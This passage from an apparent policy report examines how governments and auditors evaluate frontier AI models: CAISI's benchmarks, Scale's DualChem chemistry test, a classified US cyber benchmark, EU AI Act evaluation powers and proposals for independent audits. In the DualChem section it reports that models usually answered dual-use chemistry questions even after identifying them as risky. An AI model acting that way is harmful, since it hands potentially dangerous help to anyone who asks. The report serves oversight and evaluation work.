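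CAISI compared these figures with models' release dates and estimated that DeepSeek V4 was about eight months behind the American frontier. DeepSeek's own test results implied a gap of about two months. Most of the difference probably came from the choice of tests, since the model was the same. CAISI says it chose its tests in advance, rather than after seeing the results. It mentions no similar claim by DeepSeek, and companies generally advertise the tests on which they do well.

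CAISI's figure still depends on judgments, such as how to weight different subjects. CAISI gave equal weight to five, including abstract reasoning. The only abstract reasoning test among the nine it reported was a partly secret set of puzzles from ARC Prize, the non-profit behind ARC-AGI-3. DeepSeek V4 scored 46 per cent on it, against 79 per cent for GPT-5.5. Up to a fifth of the weight may therefore have rested largely on one private organisation's puzzles. On maths alone, DeepSeek V4 would have shown almost no lag.

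These choices are tolerable in a research report that explains them. But if the government based an export rule on how many months a foreign model lagged behind, a change in the scoring weights could change who had to comply.

### DualChem

CAISSI's first benchmark with a private partner is DualChem, a chemistry test. Scale AI, which also made SWE-bench Pro, signed a joint research agreement with the centre in February 2025 and published DualChem in October 2026. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports these details.

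Max Fenkell, Scale's head of policy, said the government chose the subject after Scale asked which area of national security to start with. Experts compiled 600 questions on topics such as designing and making molecules, and reviewers with doctoral-level knowledge checked the questions. DualChem's questions are "dual-use", meaning the answers could help with either legitimate or dangerous work, whereas most earlier tests used openly harmful requests. For example, a question might ask how to synthesise a protein using a process that could produce either a medicine or a toxin.

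Scale ran about 30 frontier models on the questions. Accuracy was generally about 50 per cent, and the best model reached about 67 per cent. With 600 questions, the margin of error on the top score is about 4 percentage points (1.96 × √(0.67 × 0.33 / 600) = 0.038), so DualChem can detect much smaller differences between models than a test of 43 problems can.

It is less clear how much danger a score of 67 per cent represents. Scale wanted to study "uplift", the extra help a novice gets from a model. But a correct answer gives no uplift if the novice could have found it in a textbook or can't carry it out in a laboratory. Measuring uplift directly would mean giving some novices the model and others only ordinary sources, then comparing their results.

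A model's score also depends on how the evaluator counts refusals. Suppose a model knows 80 per cent of the answers but refuses a quarter of the questions at random. It scores 60 per cent if refusals count as wrong and 80 per cent if they are left out. The 60 per cent figure describes what an ordinary user would get, while the 80 per cent figure describes what someone might get after disabling the safeguards.

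Scale's other finding may be more useful than the scores, because a developer could act on it without knowing any of the questions. Models' judgments of how dangerous a question was often differed from the experts', and models usually answered even when they had identified a question as dual-use. Madhu Sehwag, who led the research for Scale, expected models to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, but found no such pattern.

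### The case for Scale and the objection to it

Scale argues that governments need held-out tests such as DualChem because models learn to do well on widely available ones. Fenkell said that Scale contributed its skill in building tests, and the government contributed its knowledge of the risks and its ability to bring experts together. He added that the government must analyse the results and make the policy decisions itself.

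The arrangement is also cheap, since a federal laboratory can't pay its partner under this kind of agreement. At $1,000 each, the most that Epoch AI reportedly paid for a FrontierMath problem, 600 questions would have cost $600,000, or 6 per cent of the centre's annual $10 million, not counting the cost of reviewing the questions and running the models.

Scale stands to gain future business. Fenkell called DualChem a possible "blueprint" and said the company could build similar tests "over and over again" in any field the government cares about. A company that sells tests benefits if officials believe there are many risks to test for, though they may be right.

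The more serious objection is that Scale sells data and testing services to AI developers, including companies whose models a federal test would rank. In June 2025 Meta, which makes frontier models, bought 49 per cent of Scale. A test maker in this position might be reluctant to embarrass a large customer. It could also help that customer without cheating openly. Someone who has spent a year writing hidden chemistry questions knows what kind of training data would raise a model's score, and the company could sell the customer that data.

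There is no evidence that Scale has done either. The government chose the subject, which also limits the first problem, because Scale couldn't steer the work towards a field in which its customers looked good. But the wording of the questions, the marking and the treatment of refusals affect the result more than the subject does, and they need outside review.

FedScoop's account of the launch doesn't make clear who owns the 600 questions or who may run them. If CAISI has its own copy and the right to use it, it can test an unreleased model without telling Scale, and can continue to do so if the partnership ends. If Scale controls the questions, CAISI will have to ask the company each time, and a developer may not want its unreleased model tested by a firm that works for its competitors. An agency considering using DualChem scores in a rule would need to see the terms of ownership and use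 first.

### A classified test of hacking skills

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, two months after Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unusually strong hacking skills. Its text is in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The order gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA, the civilian cybersecurity agency, 60 days to design the following process:

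1. The agencies develop a classified benchmark of AI models' advanced cyber capabilities and set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model".
2. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is working on qualifies.
3. The NSA's director decides, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, CISA's director and others as appropriate.
4. The developer of a covered model can give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure.
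5. The developer and the government choose those partners together.

The 30-day period ends with the release to partners, and the public release may come later. The order explicitly does not authorise any compulsory licence or approval for new models, so a developer can legally decline to take part at any stage.

A developer may not feel free to refuse. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) reports that the government used an export control order that summer to shut down Anthropic's frontier models for 19 days, and that OpenAI limited access to GPT-5.6 for two weeks. De Mooy, an AI policy consultant, thinks developers have probably calculated that resisting would hurt them more than complying. CAISI apparently tested Anthropic's model a few days before the shutdown, but Transformer reports that CAISI's findings had little influence on the decision. The order gives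 CAISI no role by name, and the director of its parent institute is only one of the officials the agencies must consult.

The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August and declined to publish it, according to the Center for American Progress (2026). Semafor reports that the White House had discussed it with OpenAI and Anthropic. Two leading developers therefore know something about how the government will judge them, while smaller rivals, customers and independent researchers do not.

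Semafor also cites a Politico report that the reviews would cover only top-tier products from American developers and exempt lower-cost AI software. That would presumably leave out most open-weight models, including Chinese ones. A Chinese company would probably not volunteer for an NSA review anyway, and once it had published a model's weights, nobody could reserve the model for trusted partners. But the exemption still leaves a gap, because CAISI judged that GLM-5.2, which anyone can download, was similar in cyber capabilities to Claude Opus 4.6, an American model only four months older.

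### How much of it needs to be secret

Keeping the benchmark's tasks secret reduces the risk of contamination and prevents hostile governments from learning which attacks worry the NSA. Semafor's columnist adds that early access gives the US government a head start on offensive and defensive cyber techniques, which it would want to keep private anyway. He also doubts that there is much to reveal yet, because the science of AI safety is too immature for any agency to certify a model as safe.

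The threshold is a harder case. A developer that knew the exact threshold might train its model to score just below it, but developers that don't know even which abilities count can't predict whether their next model will be covered or plan a release date. De Mooy points to export controls, where the government has long kept its assessment methods classified but published thresholds, such as encryption key length, so that companies could check whether the rule applied to their products.

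AI has no measure as convenient as key length. The closest is the amount of computing used in training, for which an earlier federal rule set a threshold of 10²⁶ operations and the EU's AI Act sets one of 10²⁵. A developer knows this amount before training starts. But it could train a model with 9 × 10²⁵ operations, staying below the federal threshold, and then add dangerous skills through further training that uses relatively little computing. De Mooy therefore recommends a public threshold only as a first screen, followed by tests that can remain classified.

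Other parts of the process hardly need secrecy. The government could disclose how many models it has reviewed, how long the reviews took and what outcomes are possible without revealing any test tasks. De Mooy also proposes releasing a model by default when the review period ends, unless the government invokes a specific legal power to stop it. This would protect developers from open-ended delay, but it could also allow the release of a dangerous model because an understaffed agency ran out of time.

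Members of both parties have asked for more openness. In June 2026, the Republican senator Ted Budd wrote to the White House supporting the NSA's role and asking that CAISI be allowed to publish its research "to the extent possible" (Budd 2026). In August, senators requested an unclassified account of the standards for judging frontier models, with a classified annex if necessary (U.S. Senate 2026).

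Anybody can read ExploitBench, which Carnegie Mellon researchers wrote, and look for mistakes. The government owns the NSA's benchmark, but the public can't read its tasks, scoring rule or threshold. The order also doesn't require the agencies to give notice before changing any of these, though an agency must give notice when it adopts a new edition of a private standard. A model could score below the threshold one month and above it the next, and outsiders wouldn't know whether the model or the benchmark had changed.

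### Research centres as outside assessors

Outsiders with security clearances can still check a classified test. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody with the right expertise is in a position to catch errors. The order is slightly ambiguous about whether the director decides the threshold, the status of each model or both, but the Federation's reading is natural. FrontierMath showed that undetected errors are a real danger.

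The Federation proposes using federally funded research and development centres as assessors. Universities or non-profits run these centres for the government under long-term agreements. Examples include MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute and a security centre at MITRE, which runs the CVE list. The Defense Department would appoint qualified centres, and federal agencies would still make the final decision. FedRAMP, which certifies cloud companies for government use, divides the work similarly.

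These centres have secure buildings and staff with security clearances, and they already work with the agencies involved. Their agreements restrict outside work, so the main objection to Scale, that it depends on money from AI developers, doesn't apply to them.

However, they depend on the Defense Department, which includes the NSA. A centre that repeatedly told the NSA its benchmark was flawed would be criticising part of the department that funds it. The risk is smaller than it would be if a developer funded the centre, since the department presumably wants to know which models are dangerous, but it would help if the centre also reported to another body, such as a congressional committee. Florida's hurricane experts also work under contract to the state, but they report to a commission that votes in public.

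The extra step would also take time. If the assessors needed ten of the 30 days, the NSA would have 20 left for its own work. The assessors could avoid most of this delay by checking the benchmark between reviews, since a mistake in it would affect every model, and then checking only a sample of individual decisions.

The Federation also wants NIST to publish criteria for trusted partners. According to De Mooy, about 100 organisations had early access by August 2026, with no published rules on who qualified. A bank or hospital without early access may face attackers with similar tools before it can use the new model to find its own weaknesses.

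### Money, leadership and publication

CAISSI receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, published in November 2026. In July, Transformer had put the centre's funding at about $15 million and the UK institute's at almost six times as much. Transformer's figure for the centre is higher because it includes half of a two-year, $10 million loan from a government technology fund. Both accounts imply a UK budget of $80 million to $90 million.

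A House bill, the AI Security and Innovation Act, would raise CAISSI's funding to $20 million and write its duties into law. A broader draft, the Great American AI Act, would authorise $100 million, but the publication Transformer gave it almost no chance of passing in the current Congress. Executive Order 14409 provided no new money for the classified benchmark, and the Congressional Research Service notes that it is unclear what resources are available to develop it.

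The centre has also had trouble keeping a director. The White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, in April 2026 after four days in the job. Transformer attributes his removal partly to the administration's hostility towards Anthropic. Burns's successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over temporarily (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). The centre still had no permanent head in November.

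In June, administration officials told CAISI to pause its public reports while they carried out the executive order, according to a Wall Street Journal report that cited unnamed sources and is summarised in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. However, CAISI's report on GLM-5.2 is dated July, and later that month it published a joint assessment of another Chinese model, Kimi K3, with the UK institute. Officials may have made an exception for foreign models or eased the restriction for a time. By November, the Associated Press was reporting that CAISI had stopped publishing its research.

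Some subjects disappeared from CAISI's reports before the reports themselves disappeared. In November 2025, CAISI measured how heavily the Chinese model Kimi K2 Thinking censored its answers in Chinese and three other languages, but the GLM-5.2 report has no section on censorship. In August, Khanna (2026), a Democratic congressman, asked the Commerce Department about the change and pointed out that the administration's AI plan had directed CAISI to study Chinese censorship and publish its findings as appropriate.

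Two former officials told the Associated Press that the administration had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that political appointees could soften findings to please the industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and money. Both could happen, and outsiders would find it hard to detect softened findings without published results. When DualChem came out in October, Scale, the private partner, announced the results.

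### NIST's work on testing methods

Some of NIST's other work on AI testing is public. By May 2026, CAISI had sought comments on NIST AI 800-2, a draft of best practices for automated benchmark tests. It had also begun working with the non-profit OpenMined on ways to test AI while keeping data confidential. With the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for federal agencies, it had begun working on evaluation methods (Edwards, 2026, *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*).

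Common testing practices would be useful even if they were voluntary. CAISI's scores on SWE-bench Verified tend to be lower than other testers', which it attributes to differences in prompts, software and the amount of text a model may process. If every tester reported those settings in the same way, a regulator could tell whether two scores were comparable. However, guidance can't supply the test questions, which become less useful over time.

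NIST's Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation, announced in July 2026, deals with the questions more directly. NIST tests volunteers' models on held-out data. The first three tasks involve analysing images in quantum science, genomics and public safety (Bennet, 2026, *NIST Launches New Testbed Program to Evaluate AI Model Performance*). Outside organisations can also offer data for new tests, though NIST will accept very few at first.

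This may be a good model for dividing work between public and private bodies. A hospital group with unpublished scans could supply the data, and NIST could guard it and run every model in the same way, so the supplier would not have to deal with the companies being tested. NIST's face recognition tests already work similarly. But the new programme depends on volunteers, and its first tasks have little to do with hacking or chemical weapons.

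### The British comparison

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has more than three times as many staff as CAISI, according to Transformer, and builds its own cyber tests. UK AISI says each of its "narrow" tasks tests a specific skill at one of four difficulty levels. Its cyber ranges are simulated computer networks with built-in weaknesses, where a model has to plan and carry out a whole attack. UK AISI has published results for open-weight models, including GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

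In July 2026, the American and British institutes tested Kimi K3 on one of these ranges, called The Last Ones, for their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The simulated attack has 32 steps across four parts of a company's network. According to TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*, the testers gave Kimi K3 initial access, and it completed all 32 steps in one of ten attempts.

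One success in ten attempts gives a very imprecise estimate of the true success rate, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 0.3 to 45 per cent. Because the range has 32 steps, a small improvement at each step can also greatly raise the chance of finishing. If every step were equally hard and independent of the others, a 10 per cent chance of finishing would mean a 93 per cent chance of success at each step (0.93^32 ≈ 0.10). Raising that to 97 per cent would lift the chance of finishing to about 38 per cent. If a regulator set its threshold at completing the range half the time, a model that seemed safely below the threshold could come close to it after a modest upgrade.

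The UK institute can't compel developers to cooperate either, and it has no power to regulate them. Transformer attributes the institute's greater influence to its connections in government. The institute's chief technology officer also advises the prime minister on AI, and it works with the National Cyber Security Centre. Developers also appear to use its findings. The safety documents for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and for Anthropic's Mythos and Fable list several weaknesses found by the UK institute but none found by CAISI, which may have reported its findings privately.

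## Outside evaluators in European and US state AI law

Under the European Union's AI Act, the European Commission can demand access to a general-purpose AI model, one that can do many different tasks, and fine a developer that refuses. The American testing centre lacks these powers. The Commission acts through its AI Office, which is hiring contractors to build many of its tests. Lawmakers in Illinois and California have focused instead on private auditors.

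### Which models the European rules cover

The Act's strictest rules for general-purpose models cover those with "systemic risk", whose developers must assess and reduce dangers that could spread across the EU. A model qualifies if it has "high-impact capabilities", and the law presumes it has them if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The Commission can also designate a model with equivalent capabilities or impact, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. These rules are in the European Commission's *Article 51* (text as of 27 July 2026).

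Outsiders often have to estimate how much computing a developer used. A common approximation multiplies the model's parameters (its adjustable numbers) by the tokens, or word fragments, in its training data, and by six. If a model has 100 billion parameters and its developer hasn't disclosed the amount of data, assuming 15 trillion tokens gives 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just below the threshold, while assuming 20 trillion gives 1.2 × 10²⁵, just above it.

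Epoch AI and others publish such estimates. They can alert the Commission to a model whose developer has said nothing, but the Commission need not treat them as conclusive, because it can demand the developer's own figures.

Developers can also use private tests to dispute the presumption of systemic risk. According to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025), a developer whose model is above the threshold can try to show from the model's capabilities that it poses no such risk. The developer benefits from low scores, so the Commission would need to check that the developer had chosen suitable tests and made a serious effort to get high scores.

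Annex XIII of the Act lists the criteria the Commission considers when it designates a model. They include the number of parameters, the training data, the amount of computation used, the number of users, and results on benchmarks and other evaluations. The annex doesn't name any benchmark. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) gives the number of users, scalability and access to tools as examples.

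The AI Act doesn't name specific benchmarks, so it avoids the problem the EU has with its server rules, which list each test program. If the Act had named FrontierMath's Tier 4 when that test launched, its benchmark would have been saturated 14 months later. But a developer whose model is below the computing threshold can't know in advance which score might bring the model under the rules. The Commission can amend the threshold and add benchmarks through secondary legislation. Adding benchmarks would make the rules clearer but could tie them to tests that soon go out of date.

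### What the Commission can demand

The AI Office can evaluate a model for either of two reasons: the documents it has obtained don't show whether the developer is complying, or it wants to investigate a systemic risk. The European Commission's *Article 92* sets out the procedure:

1. The AI Office may first discuss the developer's internal tests and safeguards with the developer.
2. It consults the European Artificial Intelligence Board, which represents the member states.
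3. The Commission requests access, giving its reasons, a deadline and the fines for refusal.
4. Its staff or independent experts test the model.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, adopted on 20 July 2026, sets out what access the European Commission can request when it evaluates a model. The Commission can ask for the model's weights, its source code, the computers that run it, and a way to inspect and change its internal state during a test. It can ask for as much access as the developer's own employees have, if the purpose of the evaluation justifies it. The developer must not impose technical limits that would seriously hinder the evaluation.

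The Commission may also require a developer to switch off logging that would record the tests, which would help keep hidden questions secret. But the Commission would still need a way to confirm that the logging was off. It could avoid this problem by running the model on its own machines, although it would then have to protect the model's highly valuable weights from theft.

The Commission chooses the experts. It can invite applications, use a standing list, run a procurement, or appoint members of the scientific panel directly. It set the panel's size at 60 members when it invited applications (European Commission, 2025). Under the panel's rules on EUR-Lex, experts are paid for work the AI Office requests and should be independent of AI providers. The developer therefore doesn't hire its own examiner, which avoids the conflict of interest that arises when bond issuers pay for their ratings.

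In judging an expert's independence, the Commission must consider shared ownership, staff or resources, and any contracts with the developer or another AI provider over at least the previous 12 months. A contract doesn't automatically disqualify an expert. Developers can object to an appointment, but an objection is grounds for ending the appointment only if it "manifestly and unequivocally" proves that the expert doesn't meet the criteria.

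If a model appears to break the Act and could cause serious damage, the Commission can temporarily keep it off the market even before opening formal proceedings. Before fining a developer, the Commission must send it preliminary findings and give it at least 21 days to reply. The regulation protects business secrets in these proceedings, so the public may see much less of the evidence than the developer's lawyers do.

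The Commission doesn't appear to have announced a completed evaluation under Article 92 since its enforcement powers took effect in August 2026. The European Commission (2026) was still accepting applications for the AI Office's safety and compliance units until 8 September, offering initial one-year contracts that it could extend to six years in total. A specialist with a secure job at an AI company may be reluctant to move to Brussels on those terms.

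### The AI Office's €9 million tender

In 2025 the AI Office sought contractors to help it assess risks from general-purpose models. The EU AI Act Newsletter's *AI Office Tender* gives the total value as €9.08 million. The office divided the work into six lots. *Your AI safety org could get EU funding up to €9.08M*, a post encouraging AI safety groups to bid, lists the value of each lot.

| Lot | Subject | Value |
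|---|---|---|
| 1 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks | €1.80 million |
| 2 | Hacking | €2.00 million |
| 3 | Loss of human control over AI | €1.80 million |
| 4 | Harmful manipulation | €1.20 million |
| 5 | Social risks, such as discrimination | €1.20 million |
| 6 | Software for testing AI agents | €1.08 million |

For the first five lots, the contractors hold workshops with the AI Office to identify how harm might happen and propose thresholds. They write new tests, adapt public ones, and report on new models and incidents. The AI Office can also order more complicated work, such as experiments on how much a model helps a novice. The new tests must be "private to the Commission", according to a copy of the European Commission's contract notice, *Artificial Intelligence Act*.

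Private tests should reduce contamination, and the Commission won't need OpenAI's permission to show the questions to a reviewer, which it would need for OpenAI's part of FrontierMath. As with Scale AI, though, a contractor could use what it has learned to help a developer unless its contract forbids this.

FAR.AI, a non-profit research organisation, leads the group that won the first lot. Its partners are SecureBio, which studies biological threats, and SaferAI, which works on AI risk management. The subcontractors are GovAI, Nemesys Insights and Equistamp. The project runs for three years, according to *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026). FAR.AI is also a subcontractor on the manipulation lot.

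Technopolis Group, a consultancy, leads the work on social risks, with partners including the Dutch research organisation TNO and academics from Leiden and Oxford. The project began in January 2026 and will run to the end of 2028, according to Technopolis Group's *AI safety project work the European Commission's AI Office* (2026). Technopolis had previously helped the AI Office prepare its Code of Practice for developers, so it knows the rules well but may be slow to notice their weaknesses.

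The contractors' proposed thresholds deserve as much attention as their tests. The Commission will decide how much risk is acceptable, but a small group of specialists may supply most of the numbers it chooses from. The sixth lot is also more important than its price suggests, because it covers the test harness and the method for running agents, both of which can change a model's score.

The budget is modest for three years of work. If the six organisations in the first lot shared €1.8 million equally, each would receive about €100,000 a year, which might pay for one experienced specialist. The long contracts do allow the AI Office to replace tests as models improve, provided the contractors don't spend most of the money on the first version.

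### The Code of Practice and "appropriate" access

The Commission can evaluate only a few models itself, so developers and the evaluators they hire will do much of the routine testing. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the Act. Developers who sign it promise to have independent outside evaluators assess models with systemic risk, unless the model is at least as safe as a comparable one or they can't find a qualified evaluator after an early search, such as a public call open for 20 working days. A developer that can't find an evaluator must allow for the added uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

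Under the Code, the developer generally chooses the evaluator and controls access to the model. The second exception is understandable, since a developer can't hire a suitable evaluator if there isn't one. But it removes outside checks when evaluators are scarce, which is also when a developer can most easily claim that nobody suitable was available.

The Code calls for "appropriate" access but doesn't define the term. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides access into three parts: what an evaluator can do with the model, what the developer reveals about it, and how much time the evaluator has. The paper proposes three levels of access and matches each to a phrase in the Code.

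| Level | Access to the model | Information | Phrase in the Code | Possible use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Send requests and read answers | Minimal | "Best practice" | Minor updates |
| AL2 | See some internal workings | Substantial | "The state of the art" | Large gains in ability |
| AL3 | See all internal workings and retrain the model | Comprehensive | "More innovative" | Release decisions that depend on the results |

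If a model has a 2 per cent chance of giving the correct next step in a dangerous procedure, an evaluator at AL1 who asks 50 times has about a 36 per cent chance of never seeing it (0.98^50 = 0.36). At AL2, the evaluator may be able to read the model's probability for each possible next word, and would see the 2 per cent immediately if the step is a single word. The difference matters because a determined user could ask thousands of times.

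Evaluators are also often short of time. Apollo Research, a testing organisation, and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. That is long enough for an evaluator to run tests it has already written, but it leaves little time to investigate an odd result or design a new test for an unexpected skill. Some other evaluations have lasted more than 20 working days.

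The match with the Code is Charnock and colleagues' own interpretation, and they expect the standards to change. Under that interpretation, the Code may require little, because a developer could offer the lowest level and call it "best practice". The Commission could fix this by stating which level it expects for each kind of release.

### Leaks and the developer's own staff

Deeper access increases the risk that an evaluator will reveal a developer's secrets. Even the probabilities a model assigns to words can help someone work out its size and design. An evaluator who learns how to get around a company's safeguards could leak the method, and a firm that works for several developers could unintentionally carry ideas between them. A dishonest evaluator could use a version of the model without safeguards to plan a cyberattack.

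Charnock and colleagues argue that existing precautions would probably control these risks. A developer can let evaluators study a model through a restricted interface without handing over its weights, or show them sensitive documents in a guarded room. It can also give them accounts that expire and log what they do. However, a log kept to detect theft also shows the developer which questions the evaluators asked. A third party could solve this by holding the log and opening it only after a suspected leak.

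These precautions take time from the developer's staff, who are also preparing the release. Common rules for evaluations would reduce negotiation, and a single contact person would make the work easier to coordinate. Charnock and colleagues add that companies already volunteer for outside tests, so the benefits of expanding access might outweigh the drawbacks. But their volunteering is weak evidence that they'd find deeper access worthwhile, because they have mostly volunteered for short tests with limited access.

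### Three designs from Illinois and California

Illinois SB 315 provides for annual audits of large AI developers from 2028. These audits don't depend on a regulator first suspecting a problem, which is an advantage over the Commission's powers. But they are infrequent for this industry, since a developer could release a model in February and replace it before an auditor arrives in December.

The value of such an audit depends heavily on what the auditor measures. An auditor who only compares each company with its own safety plan would fail one that promises to test every model for help with biological weapons but skips a test, and pass one that promises very little and does it. If developers also choose and pay their auditors, as companies normally do with accountants, they can replace an auditor who asks for a better plan.

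An early 2025 version of California's SB 813 would have let the state's attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI developers. Each body would have proposed its own way to measure and reduce risk. A developer could have chosen one of these bodies and paid it for certification, which would have given the developer some protection in lawsuits over injuries and property damage.

This design resembles the old American system of approved credit rating agencies. It could produce better methods than a government would write, because the bodies could experiment and copy what worked. But developers could look for the body with the easiest standards, as bond issuers shop among rating agencies. The attorney general could withdraw approval from lenient bodies if the office had enough expertise to recognise them.

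California AB 1405 is mainly about auditors. Its 2025 version proposed a public register of auditors, run by a state agency, and a way for people to report an auditor's misconduct. A hospital could use the register to check who had audited a product. The register would publish information about auditors but not the results of their audits. Registration alone doesn't show that an auditor is competent, and it doesn't determine which test to use or how to pay for it.

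### Who could do the work

Illinois will need auditors by 2028, and the European Code already depends on them. British procurement records give a mixed picture of their supply. Find Tender's *Commissioned Review of AISI's Risk Assessment Methodologies* records a contract worth about £64,000 to review the UK AI Security Institute's methods. The institute received one bid and gave the work to SaferAI in October 2025, citing an "absence of competition for technical reasons". But three months earlier it had received 18 bids for a contract to help with research and tests on hacking and autonomous AI, according to Find Tender's *AISI Research and Evals Partner for Cyber and Autonomous Capabilities*.

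The shortage therefore probably varies by subject. Many companies can test software security, but fewer know how to judge whether a model could help someone make a virus more dangerous. SecureBio writes biological tests for the EU and has an earlier contract with the US centre (SecureBio, 2026). Sharing a supplier may save effort, but both governments could miss a danger that SecureBio overlooks.

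Evaluators also depend on the companies they examine. A developer usually grants access to private information under an individual contract whose terms the public rarely sees. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), the developer can influence when the evaluator works, what it studies and what it publishes. Even an unpaid evaluator may soften its criticism if it hopes to test the developer's next model.

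### Proposals for independent audits

Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors examine a developer's whole organisation, including its security, its decisions and the models it uses only internally. They define four levels of assurance. They recommend the first, which corresponds to the best current practice, for frontier AI in general. They recommend that the leading developers soon reach the second, at which auditors see more private information and rely less on the company's statements. At the fourth, auditors could rule out serious deception by the developer, but the third and fourth levels aren't yet feasible.

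An audit can go out of date within days if the developer changes the model or its surrounding software. Brundage and colleagues therefore want each report to state its assumptions and to expire automatically when those assumptions no longer hold. This would suit the Illinois timetable, since the annual audit could cover matters that change slowly, such as management, and major releases could prompt extra checks.

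To protect auditors' independence, they recommend that auditors disclose their financial ties and use standard contracts that make it harder for developers to shop for a favourable auditor. People who move between auditors and AI companies would have to wait before working on related audits. A non-profit body would supervise the auditors and could withdraw their accreditation, and the government would approve the body's standards. The body would resemble the board that Congress created to oversee accountants after the Enron scandal.

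Their only comment on payment is that alternatives to having the developer pay deserve urgent study. A regulator could collect a fee from every large developer and assign the auditors itself. The industry would still pay, but an auditor couldn't lose its next job by displeasing one company. Auditors might try to please the regulator instead, so it would need to rotate them and check their work.

*Frontier AI Auditing* has many authors who work for organisations that evaluate AI or might sell audits, including METR, Apollo Research and the AI Underwriting Company. They know the practical problems, and they could benefit if governments made audits compulsory. Their proposal to have someone audit the auditors makes that interest less troubling, but it would add to the cost.

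An independent auditor doesn't have to write every test. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, a 2025 memo from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, says a government can build a test itself, hire a contractor, give a grant to an outside group, or leave the work to AI companies. It recommends first identifying who can build a given test and then who is suitable. A government should probably build a test that requires classified knowledge of nuclear weapons. A developer may be the only one able to build a test that depends on its model's internal workings, but someone else should check that test.

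Cost is a fair objection for small companies and minor updates. The European Commission's *New paper in Science* (2026) introduces a paper that the AI Office and the Commission's research centre helped write on how to get useful information about risks without excessive testing. For the largest developers, the fees are small compared with the cost of training a model. Delay may cost them more, because 20 working days means four weeks of lost sales if testing starts only when the model is ready. Testing an earlier version avoids the delay, but the evaluator must then repeat enough of the work to show that the final version behaves the same way.

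Outside evaluation requires a fairly small workforce. Suppose ten developers each release four major models a year, and each model takes five specialists 20 working days to evaluate. That adds up to 4,000 working days a year, or about 18 people working 220 days each. But if all ten developers released a model in the same month, they would need 50 specialists at once, and a biologist couldn't replace a security researcher.

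Strict independence rules make that shortage worse. If regulators excluded everyone who had worked for an AI company in the past year, they would lose many of the people who best understand the models. Regulators could keep more of these experts by paying evaluators enough that they don't need contracts from developers. The EU's contract on biological and chemical weapons risks probably pays too little for that, at roughly €100,000 a year per organisation.
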